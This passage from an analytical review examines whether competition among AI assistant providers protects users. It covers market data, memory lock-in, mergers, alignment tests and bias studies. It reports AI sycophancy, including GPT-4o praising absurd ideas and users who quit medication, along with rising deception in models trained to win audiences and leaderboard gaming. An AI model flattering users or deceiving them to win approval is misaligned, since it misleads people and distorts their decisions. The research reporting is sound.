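Users in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model have to choose one platform and stay with it, but many real users switch platforms or use several. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025. Of 170 active users, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Respondents rated Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek about equally but gave different reasons for adopting them: answer quality for Claude, the interface for ChatGPT and other people's recommendations for DeepSeek.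 Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% of respondents used AI almost every day, so the results probably overstate how common it is for ordinary users to use more than one assistant.

Firms seem to behave similarly. In a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, reported by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, most said they used several models at once.

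Someone who already uses two models can ask both the same question and take her next question to the better one, so a new provider doesn't have to persuade her to give anything up. Using several models also spreads her data among providers, which reduces the largest provider's advantage.

In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. The researchers attribute this difference to habit and defaults. Another possible explanation is that people who have already left one product are harder to please.

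The market for consumer apps remains concentrated, but how concentrated depends on the measure. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (McCarthy and Sokol, 2026) puts ChatGPT's share at around 79%, Gemini's at 12% and Claude's at under 1%. These shares give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares, of about 0.64, where 1 is a monopoly. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that put ChatGPT's share of global users at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, after it fell below 50% for the first time in March. The two sources may count different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that ChatGPT's share collapsed within a few months.

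A provider can have a large market share and still face strong competition if its customers would leave when it served them badly. McCarthy and Sokol's data offer little evidence on whether they would. Major launches coincided with growth in the whole market and took few users from rivals. When OpenAI released a model, Claude's user base grew too. *Three Winning AI Strategies*, a journal article by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, also reports this finding, using data on mobile apps from 2023 to 2025. If a provider loses no customers when a rival releases a better model, the release puts little pressure on it to improve. The pressure may come instead from people who have not yet chosen an assistant, and it would weaken as their number falls.

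In February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, millions of users moved towards Claude in what became known as the "QuitGPT" movement. According to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026), Claude's active users rose sharply, but OpenAI's total barely changed because the controversy also brought new people to AI assistants. Users could leave in large numbers, but in a growing market their leaving hardly hurt the company.

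Prices suggest stronger competition, at least for customers who pay by the amount of text they process. The OECD estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Lower computing costs may explain part of the fall, but a provider without serious rivals would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

RAND, a policy research organisation, argues that differences among users will keep several groups of AI products in use. Its April 2026 working paper, *Multi-Ecosystem Competition in Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Diffusion*, adapts a standard model of how new technologies spread. Pascal published a ChatGPT summary of the paper as *No One Model to Rule Them All*, and its details may be inaccurate. According to this summary, users adopt the product with the highest "relative net value", which is its value to them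 minus its cost, compared with the alternatives. A bank may want the most capable model, a small business a cheap one and a hospital one that meets its legal obligations, so no single product wins everywhere. Early products benefit from habit and switching costs, but only while they remain good enough.

This is a reason to expect several providers to survive, which the earlier theorems also require. But it applies to groups large enough to pay for a product, and one company could still dominate within each group. According to the Smith School, the researchers behind the app data also warn that the present conditions of rapid market growth, abundant capital and unsettled user preferences are temporary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that governments should act before large technology companies extend their market power further.

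### Memory as a switching cost

An assistant that remembers a doctor's patients, writing style and past decisions becomes more useful to her over time, but also harder to leave. If the stored memory is worth 10 a month to her and she can't transfer it, her provider can charge up to 10 more than an equally good rival, or offer a service worth up to 10 less to her at the same price, before she gains by switching. The large platform in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model has a similar advantage, but it comes from other people's data rather than the user's own.

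Competition may return some of that money to users in advance. If two companies expect to earn an extra 10 a month from each doctor once she has settled in, they will offer free trials or low prices to sign her up. But a low price in the first year doesn't ensure good advice in the fifth, and it doesn't help users who signed up before they knew how much the memory would matter.

Using several assistants helps a user less than she might expect, because each remembers only what she has told it. To get the full benefit of memory, she has to keep her conversations with one provider, which ties her more closely to it.

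The remedy is to let a user take the assistant's memory with her when she switches. Copying old conversations is technically easy, and a rival's model can read them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a portable copy of personal data they have provided to a company. That right is generally understood to cover what a user typed but not what the provider inferred from it, such as a profile of her preferences. A rival could try to infer the same things from the conversations, so switching may take little effort if the assistant mostly answers questions. It will take more if the assistant is connected to a hospital's records and procedures, since the hospital would have to rebuild those connections.

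Portability would also remove an obstacle in the personalized game, where a rival without a user's history may be unable to offer her the ideal conversation rule.

### Collusion and mergers

If the two companies selling the careful model merged or agreed not to undercut each other, its price would rise from about 12 to just under 50. The doctor would get equally good advice, but nearly all of its value to her would go to the companies. A merger could also reduce quality. In the illustration with values of 60 and 90, a single company with everybody's data could provide a service worth 90 to each user, but without a rival, users would not be guaranteed even 60.

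In Wei and colleagues' model, the platforms' payoffs add up to the average score that users get, so a company that owned both platforms would choose the best pair of models for users. In the example with three models, it would offer models 2 and 3 and raise the average from 0.84 to 0.855, because it would have nothing to gain by taking type A users from itself. But this assumes that a platform's revenue always rises with its users' satisfaction. A monopolist whose customers have nowhere else to go could cut quality to save money, and their model leaves out costs and the option of using no platform.

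For influence-seeking providers, the effect of a merger depends on how their interests conflict. The makers of drugs A and B each valued a correct prescription at 0.3 and a sale of their own drug at 0.7. If they merge, the combined company gets 0.7 whichever of the two drugs the doctor prescribes, plus 0.6 if it is the right one for the patient, so it tells her everything. The merger removes the bias because the makers' interests were exactly opposed, except for the interest in a correct prescription that both shared with the doctor.

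The merger does no harm when A and B are the only drugs, but it does when a third of patients need drug C, whose maker has no model. The merged company gets 0.6 when a patient who needs C receives it and 0.7 when that patient receives A or B instead, so it hides C, and only two thirds of patients get the right drug. When the makers of A and B competed for a doctor who picked one model, she learned the right drug for every patient.

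An agreement between the two makers to hide C would have the same effect as a merger. It might be easier to keep secret than an agreement on prices, because a doctor who never hears about C has little reason to suspect anything. A third company that sold advice to doctors by subscription and had no stake in any of the drugs could undermine the agreement by offering a model that recommended C when patients needed it.

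## Do providers' interests differ enough?

The theorems about influence-seeking providers guarantee a user protection only if some weighted sum of the providers' utilities is close to her own. Nobody can observe a company's utility function directly, so Collina and colleagues instead tested the condition on the scores that language models give to moral choices and films, and on their answers to opinion surveys.

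### Tests with simulated providers

In the single-user paper, Collina and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right). The prompt told the model to answer as an everyday person who relies on gut feeling, and its scores served as the user's utility. The researchers then had another model reword this prompt in 100 ways, and the 100 resulting personas served as the providers. A second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The user's utility was the average rating real people gave each film, and the providers were 100 personas of a typical filmgoer.

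The researchers fitted non-negative weights to reproduce the user's scores on part of the data, then measured the error on the rest. With all 100 personas available, the mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single persona's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. The best fit used only about 18 personas for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. The results were similar when the researchers started from six contrasting characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, or from fans of six film genres.

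The guarantee depends on the error, though, not its square. Taking square roots gives a drop in typical error of about 31% for ETHICS and 50% for MovieLens.

A plain average of the personas did poorly, and for MovieLens it was worse than the best single persona. This counts against the idea that providers' misses are mere noise. If 100 personas missed the user's utility independently, their average would have about a hundredth of the squared error of a typical persona. These personas evidently shared errors, which is unsurprising when they differ only in the wording of their instructions. (Part of the shared error may be a constant, such as rating every film too generously, which the market alignment condition ignores.)

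A third test used the answers of individual people. OpinionQA is a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with answers from the respondents and from nine language models. A user's utility was 1 for the respondent's answer and 0 for the others, while a model's utility for each answer was the probability it assigned to it. For 50 random respondents from each of four surveys, a weighted combination of models fitted better than the best single model, and the error generally fell as researchers added models. This is a fairly low bar, since a combination can put all its weight on the best model, whereas the theorems require the remaining error to be small.

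### Simulated markets

The single-user paper also simulates the game itself, in the version where the user picks one model. Each provider starts with the rule it would choose as a monopolist, and the user picks the provider whose rule serves her best. The rejected providers then take turns, each looking for a rule that both it and the user would prefer to the current one. The process stops when none of them can find one.

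One of the simulated markets has three states of the world, each with a different right policy. The right policy is worth 0.92 to the user, a safe policy is worth 0.78 in every state, and anything else is worth 0.10. The first provider gets 0.95 from the right policy in state 1 but only 0.10 from the right policy in the other two states, where it prefers the safe policy, which gives it 0.70. Likewise, the second provider wants the right policy only in state 2, and the third only in state 3.

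Suppose the states are equally likely and providers can't randomise. If the first provider is the only one, it recommends the right policy in state 1 and the safe one otherwise, which gives the user 0.83. If the second provider joins, she gets at least 0.87, because it can attract her by also recommending the right policy in state 2. With all three providers she gets 0.92, the most that anyone could give her, even though each provider wants her to choose the right policy in only one state.

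In all the simulated markets, the user did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. Some imperfectly aligned markets left her exactly at the bound, so it cannot be tightened in general, but most did better. In most cases, adding just a second provider brought a significant gain. The simulations confirm the theorem's logic, but they provide no evidence that real providers' interests resemble those in the tables.

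### Groups of Americans as users

For the many-user paper, Collina and colleagues again used OpinionQA and treated demographic groups as users. A group's utility for an answer is the share of its members who chose it, so an answer that 60% of very conservative respondents chose is worth 0.6 to that group. A model's utility is the probability it assigns to the answers the groups pick, averaged over the groups. The researchers divided the population in nine ways, including by ideology, religion and income. They used two surveys, one from 2017 on gender and health and one from 2021 on the economy and democracy.

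Weak Market Alignment fitted better as the number of models grew, though the gains diminished. Strong Market Alignment, which requires each provider's utility to match a weighted sum of the users' utilities, had a 30–40% larger error.

The bigger problem with the strong condition is that every provider may place little weight on some users. When each provider has to offer all users the same model, a user can fall short of her benchmark by up to 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any relevant provider places on her. Collina and colleagues call 1/λ the transfer factor. With only one provider, the highest transfer factor of any ideological group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models reduced it by orders of magnitude, because different models placed weight on different groups.

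Even a factor of 7 is demanding, because ε must be below about 0.007 to keep the loss below 0.1. But 7 is not far from the best possible result in this test. If a model's utility were exactly the average of five groups' utilities, each group would have a weight of 1/5, so the transfer factor would be 5. This also helps explain why the factor rose when Collina and colleagues divided the population into more groups. The guarantee did not improve, because the factor rose faster than the fitting error fell.

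Very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest ideological group to fit. By religion, the hardest were Protestants in the 2017 survey and agnostics in the 2021 survey. The error for the hardest groups was 5–20% above the average for their division of the population. Mormon and Jewish respondents, both small groups, depended heavily on a few specific models, which gave them high transfer factors. These factors stabilized only with four or five models in the division by religion, compared with two or three in most other divisions. Such a group could lose most of its protection if one company left the market.

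### What the survey tests leave open

The theorems use the largest error over all combinations of actions and states, while the tests measure an average. A root mean squared error of 0.05 is compatible with an error of 0.5 in one case out of a hundred, and a guarantee based on that worst case would be worthless. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a small average error is necessary but not sufficient. The theorem could tolerate a large error in a case that never arises in equilibrium, but a survey can't show which cases those are.

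The models in OpinionQA also date from 2023 or earlier and come from only two companies, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Several are versions of the same company's model, so the sample is not much like a market with half a dozen large rivals.

Most importantly, a model's survey answers are not the same as its maker's interests. A drug maker's model could match doctors' opinions on every Pew survey question and still recommend the maker's own drug too often. And a model that leans left on gender questions may belong to a company that doesn't care how people answer them. The tests show that combinations of models can imitate people's opinions better than single models can, which is a first step. Collina and colleagues leave open how an auditor could check the condition in a real market.

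### How alike are current models?

If newer models are more alike than those in OpinionQA, the tests may overstate how much they differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how close the vectors were. The average similarity for each pair of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used some of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases.

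However, answers to the same request share a topic, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold used in the earlier paper. Pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for shared topics. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

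*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with human volunteers' answers to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Some of this gap may come from length, because the models' answers were about four times as long and the researchers checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from one model.

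Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), who both work for the company Glasp, compared the sentences that models and human readers mark as worth highlighting in 120 web documents. The agreement score was 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed about five times as much as two readers did. But *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that models released from 2024 to 2026 converged in the overall meaning of their answers, yet moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures on which the distance between them changed significantly. Many of these measures concern wording and layout, which matter less to a doctor than which drug the model recommends.

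Agreement also varies from task to task. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which collected one-word answers from 105 models, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies in 28 of 96 categories. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.61 between the scores that two frontier models from different companies gave the same texts.

Shared errors bear more directly on market alignment, because one argument for the condition is that developers all aim at the user's goals and miss them independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.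 Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A simple formula shows what shared errors do to the noise argument. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the models' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 models reduces the typical error to a tenth of a single model's. If ρ is 0.25 (an illustrative value, not an estimate from the data), averaging 100 models reduces it only to about half, and adding more models barely helps. Better weights can't remove an error that all the models share equally, because the weights can't be negative.

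Models share value judgements too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of several everyday requests, participants chose between answers selected to reflect different values. For example, a chatbot could respond to a grieving person by affirming their faith or by offering secular comfort. People within each country preferred widely different values. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models. Almost all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and an emphasis on economic and physical security. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

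But the models could give more varied answers when prompted to. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from each model in the usual way, and on average only 15% of these sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. When they instead asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Data from one model prompted in this way was also better for teaching models varied preferences than ordinary samples from 21 models.

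### Similar answers do not imply similar interests

None of these studies measures what providers want. Two models may agree because competition has made both disclose everything, as with the makers of drugs A and B, or because their providers share a bias, as with the two insurers. Someone who sees only that the models agree can't tell which kind of market produced the agreement.

How much the similarity matters therefore depends on the reason for expecting market alignment. If models are misaligned because training is imprecise, their behaviour is the best available evidence of what they in effect optimise for, and shared errors weaken the case for market alignment. If they are misaligned because companies want to influence users, the relevant evidence is how those companies earn money and who controls them.

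The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a provider could do much of what is needed to serve religious users by adding a sentence of instructions. Yet 21 models had much the same default values, which suggests that few of their makers saw much to gain from a different default, or that they expected users to ask for what they wanted.

### Advertising

In early 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users, while Anthropic publicly promised to keep advertising out of Claude. OpenAI has said that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The two companies have different business models, but this doesn't mean that their interests balance in the way the theorems require.

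The biases of the makers of A and B cancelled because each maker had its own model. But if some providers did let advertisers influence their answers, the maker of A could pay all of those providers, and their assistants would all lean towards A.

Providers that depend on advertising also share an interest in persuading users to buy something. If, for illustration, each values a good decision at 0.3 and a purchase at 0.7, the smallest possible error is 0.5, as it was when the maker of drug C had no model. The theorem then guarantees the user nothing. If another provider valued the user not buying at the same 0.7, the condition would hold exactly. An insurer or a public health service might have such an interest when the product is an expensive drug, but for most consumer goods it is hard to think of anybody who would.

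A provider without advertising does not fill this gap. Refusing advertisements removes a reason to encourage purchases but doesn't create a reason to discourage them. If a provider doesn't care what the user buys, its utility is constant and adds nothing useful to the weighted sum. Anthropic's promise instead helps users through ordinary competition for customers, because a user who notices that one assistant's advice favours advertisers can switch to another.

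This kind of competition matters for advertising because a provider that loses a user also loses the revenue from the advertisements she would have seen. Competition can therefore push down the bias in its advice, much as it pushes down a price. In the earlier example, a careful model cost 12 a month to run. If the user pays nothing, advertisers must cover that cost, so competition can reduce the bias only to the level that brings in 12 a month. To reduce it further, the user would have to make up the lost revenue herself.

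### Engagement

Even if advertisements don't affect the answers, they give a provider an incentive to prolong conversations, because longer conversations have room for more advertisements. Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for refusing advertising.

Other business models create their own biases. A company that charges by the amount of text gains from long answers, while one that charges a flat monthly fee gains from short answers, even ones that are too short, because each additional message costs it a little money. These interests at least partly conflict, and the length a user wants could plausibly fall between the lengths the two companies favor.

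All AI providers gain when a user comes back, and few, if any, would earn more if she learned to manage without an assistant. This is one reason to expect all of them to flatter users, even in a competitive market.

### Owners' politics

Providers' interests seem more likely to differ on politics, because the people who control AI companies disagree about it. Collina and colleagues cite concerns that companies train models to move users towards their creators' politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how models describe political figures in the six official UN languages. The models' moral judgements differed by their makers' region. Models from the United States also differed from one another on progressive values.

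Most models lean the same way, however. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play to place eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that the average was not significantly different from zero. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence on Grok as mixed, since some evaluations put it with the left-leaning majority and another found it the only one of eight models to lean right.

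Market alignment doesn't require equal numbers on each side, so a majority of seven to one would not in itself be a problem. As an illustration, we can treat these scores as measures of what the providers want. GPT scored about 29, so an average with a weight of 0.79 on Grok and 0.21 on GPT would be zero, which would suit a centrist. But no weighted average of the eight scores can be below the lowest score, −8, so a strongly conservative user would fall outside the range. This would fit the finding that very conservative respondents were the hardest ideological group to match in OpinionQA.

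Models' biases also vary by issue, which an overall score doesn't show. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on propositions from the Swedish election campaign. Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), while the other five on average supported it (+0.83). Grok also took a harder line on immigration and crime, but the others leaned the same way, less strongly. For example, Grok scored +1.07 on life sentences for teenagers, and the others averaged +0.36. The market therefore offers opposing biases on legal gender but perhaps not on immigration and crime. Similarly, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini both leaned towards Ukraine in its war with Russia but differed on Israel and Palestine.

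Providers' interests may conflict most when the providers are from different countries. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) cites audits in which DeepSeek's model subtly favoured a China-centric perspective. A user who wants a fair account of a dispute between China and the United States might benefit from access to models from both.

All of this evidence is about outputs, and a political lean can come from the training data without anybody at the company wanting it. If the owner has no stake in how users vote, competition has no political interest to act on, and the lean is another shared error.

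### Opposed and shared biases

The table sorts these interests by whether they lead providers to steer users in different directions. Apart from the political evidence, it is based on reasoning about incentives, not measurements.

| What the provider wants | Do providers oppose one another? |
|---|---|
| Sales of its own products | Yes, if the makers of all the relevant products offer models |
| Sales of its advertisers' products | Only partly, since one advertiser can pay many providers |
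| A purchase of any kind | Rarely, since few providers gain when a user buys nothing |
| Support for its owner's politics | On some issues |
| Longer or shorter answers | Partly, depending on how it charges |
| Frequent use of its assistant | No |
| Protection from blame for bad advice | Probably not |

The last row could matter a great deal in medicine. A company may face a lawsuit if its model recommends a drug that harms a patient, but it gets little credit if the drug works. So every company has a reason to recommend caution more often than a well-informed doctor would want. Adding more companies with the same incentives would not change this, as with the two insurers, but adding one that earned more when patients recovered might.

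## Can users tell which model serves them?

Providers with suitably opposed interests compete to serve a user only if she rewards the one that serves her best. In the theorem where she picks a single model, Collina and colleagues therefore assume she finds the one that gives her the highest expected utility. To do this, she has to know how each model would respond in every situation she might face, interpret its answers correctly, and judge the resulting decisions by her own standards.

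Users can't see a model's conversation rule directly. In the single-user paper, Collina and colleagues suggest that a user learns it from experience, because she knows which product she is using and how it has answered her and others before.

Users can learn about large differences between models from experience much sooner than small ones. Suppose one model names the right treatment for 90% of a doctor's patients and another for 60%. If she tries each model on ten patients and breaks any tie with a coin toss, she will pick the better one about 95% of the time. If the second model is right for 85% instead, she needs about 235 patients per model to choose as reliably. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless sourced.) But choosing the 85% model would mean the wrong treatment for only 5 more patients in every 100, so slow learning is not a serious objection to the theorem. A bigger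 problem is that she may never find out which treatments were right.

### Choice, approval and benefit

What a user chooses, what he approves of afterwards and what benefits him can all differ. Suppose a man has a cold that will pass within a week whatever he does. He wants to recover quickly and avoid side effects. One model promises that a supplement will cure him by tomorrow, another recommends antibiotics, and a third tells him to rest.

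He chooses the model that recommends the supplement because it promises the most. The next day he is still ill and regrets his choice. Antibiotics don't work against viruses and would have upset his stomach, but if he had taken them, he would have recovered within the week anyway and given the model that recommended them a high rating. Rest was the best advice by his own standards, but he might have rated it below the antibiotics because it seemed to do nothing.

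Competition helps him only if he tends to choose the models that benefit him. If he learned from his regrets, he would stop using the model that sold him the supplement, but not the one that recommended antibiotics, because he can't observe how he would have fared without them.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models from American, European and Chinese developers. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

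The Decoder describes one of them, in which somebody had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Reddit users' views on manners aren't definitive, but Cheng and colleagues report that their finding held when they used other human judges.

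They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. Half of the models were instructed to take the participant's side, and half to take the opposite view. The table compares the people who received agreement with those who received criticism.

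| | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict, live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

In the remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery changed their judgement just as much. General scepticism about AI may therefore not protect a user from flattery.

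Participants preferred the model that made them less willing to repair a relationship. That preference would make competition reward models for a harmful effect, but the experiments don't establish how strongly a real market would do so. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the critical model in the live conversations had instructions to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants therefore preferred a flattering model to a harshly critical one, and no group talked to a balanced one. The researchers explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

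The live experiment also deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people the model supported may have been in the right. Each participant saw only one model and rated it immediately. They might have rated the flattering model differently if they had read both replies side by side, or if they had rated it after a friend had stopped calling.

Consulting several models helps less when they all flatter. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic of the 11 models endorsed users far more often than people did, so a second opinion will often repeat the first. A more promising method, which Collina and colleagues mention, is to show one model's answer to the others and ask for criticism. If the user presents the answer as somebody else's, the other models should be less likely to defend it. She could also describe the quarrel from the other person's side, because a model that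 sides with whoever is asking would then contradict its earlier verdict. However, a user will only try these checks if she already suspects that she might be wrong, and flattery makes that less likely.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the updated model praised absurd business ideas and applauded people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

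In its account of the episode, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

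A few users noticed the problem and publicized it, which damaged OpenAI's reputation within a weekend. The company quickly reversed its decision without a regulator having to intervene, and people who trust competition can cite this in their favor. However, individual users' ratings had helped cause the problem, and the trial with ordinary users had failed to catch it. OpenAI also withdrew the update before many people could have left for a rival, so the episode is better evidence that bad publicity influences providers than that users switching does.

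Bad publicity works best against flattery that is extreme enough to ridicule. A provider is harder to embarrass over a reply that sounds sensible and takes the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found high rates of ordinary flattery across models that no company withdrew. The version of GPT-4o they tested dates from November 2024, before the update.

Users also do not always welcome a correction. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. So many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Some missed its warmth and others had built their work around it, so it is unclear how many wanted the flattery.

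### Models trained to win an audience

Sycophancy might be a side effect of current training methods, one that providers will learn to remove. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to beat a competitor makes it less honest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

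For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that got more votes. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked new messages written before and after training for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each problem, using the second version of the training.

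| | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign message with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign message with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media post with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media post that encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

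Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as the 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Their abstract sometimes pairs a competitive gain from one model or training method with an increase in harm from another. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods.

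The trained models won more often. Llama's trained sales pitches beat the original model's in about 56% of simulated comparisons, and 925 comparisons by real people gave almost exactly the same figure. But only 2.6% of Llama's trained pitches misrepresented the product. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain less than half of the gain, so the rest must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. In this task, at least, deception was a small by-product of becoming more persuasive, and a provider that screened out misleading pitches could have kept most of its advantage.

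The simulated customers also couldn't punish a lie, because they saw two pitches but not the true product description, and they never received the product. Real customers can return a product or leave a bad review. El and Zou's result therefore applies best where the audience can't check a claim even later, as with many political messages, and less well to a doctor who sees her patients again.

### Rankings by user vote

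A user who can't test every model herself might rely on the judgements of many others. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by such judgements. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The site converts the votes into scores like chess ratings. Under the usual formula, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

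Hiding the models' names prevents visitors from voting for a brand, but it doesn't help them recognise a false answer. It also hides each model's record, so visitors can't punish a model that misled them before. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* adds that developers may fit their models too closely to the formats and topics popular on the site.

Providers can also distort the ranking without changing how people vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena allowed a few favoured providers, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, to privately test several versions of a model and publish only their preferred version's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

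Some of that gain can be luck. Every score contains random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote. If ten equally good models are tested, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. An experiment on the real site confirmed that a provider could gain an advantage by submitting several identical copies of a model. Small companies that test one version don't get this advantage, so a user who follows the ranking may overlook a model that would serve her better.

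Independent evaluators can correct some of these faults. They can require providers to publish every result, and use experts to check answers that ordinary visitors can't judge. Keeping their questions secret prevents providers from training on them, but also makes the evaluators harder to check. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require behavioural tests before a model's release.

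Users with different values can't tell from an evaluator's single overall ranking which model suits each of them. A doctor who puts survival first and another who puts comfort first may need different models, even if they agree on every fact about how the models behave. They would learn more from separate scores for accuracy, flattery and the treatments each model favours, because each doctor could then apply her own weights.

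### Flaws that some users can avoid

Companies know a great deal about their rivals' products but may not expose the hidden flaws in them. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in 2006, and their examples included cheap printers that need expensive ink. A company that warns buyers about a rival's expensive ink may gain nothing, because a buyer who understands the trick can still buy the rival's cheap printer and print less.

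The same logic can apply to AI assistants. Suppose every assistant costs 12 a month to run. The existing ones steer users towards overpriced products and earn 10 a month in commissions from each user who follows the advice, and that user overpays by the same amount. Four users in five don't notice. The others check the recommendations elsewhere, which takes effort worth 2 a month to them. Each provider therefore earns an average commission of 8 per user, and competition pushes its subscription price down to 4. An honest assistant earns no commissions and has to charge 12. The table shows each user's total monthly cost.

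| | Existing assistant | Honest assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User who doesn't notice the steering | 4 + 10 = 14 | 12 |
| User who knows about it | 4 + 2 = 6 | 12 |

Users who don't notice the steering would be better off with the honest assistant, but they see only that it costs 12 and the other costs 4. If the honest company explains the steering to them, they can keep the cheaper assistant and check its recommendations, at a total cost of 6. The honest company would pay to inform them and gain no customers, so the steering continues even though any company could expose it and competition has removed all excess profit.

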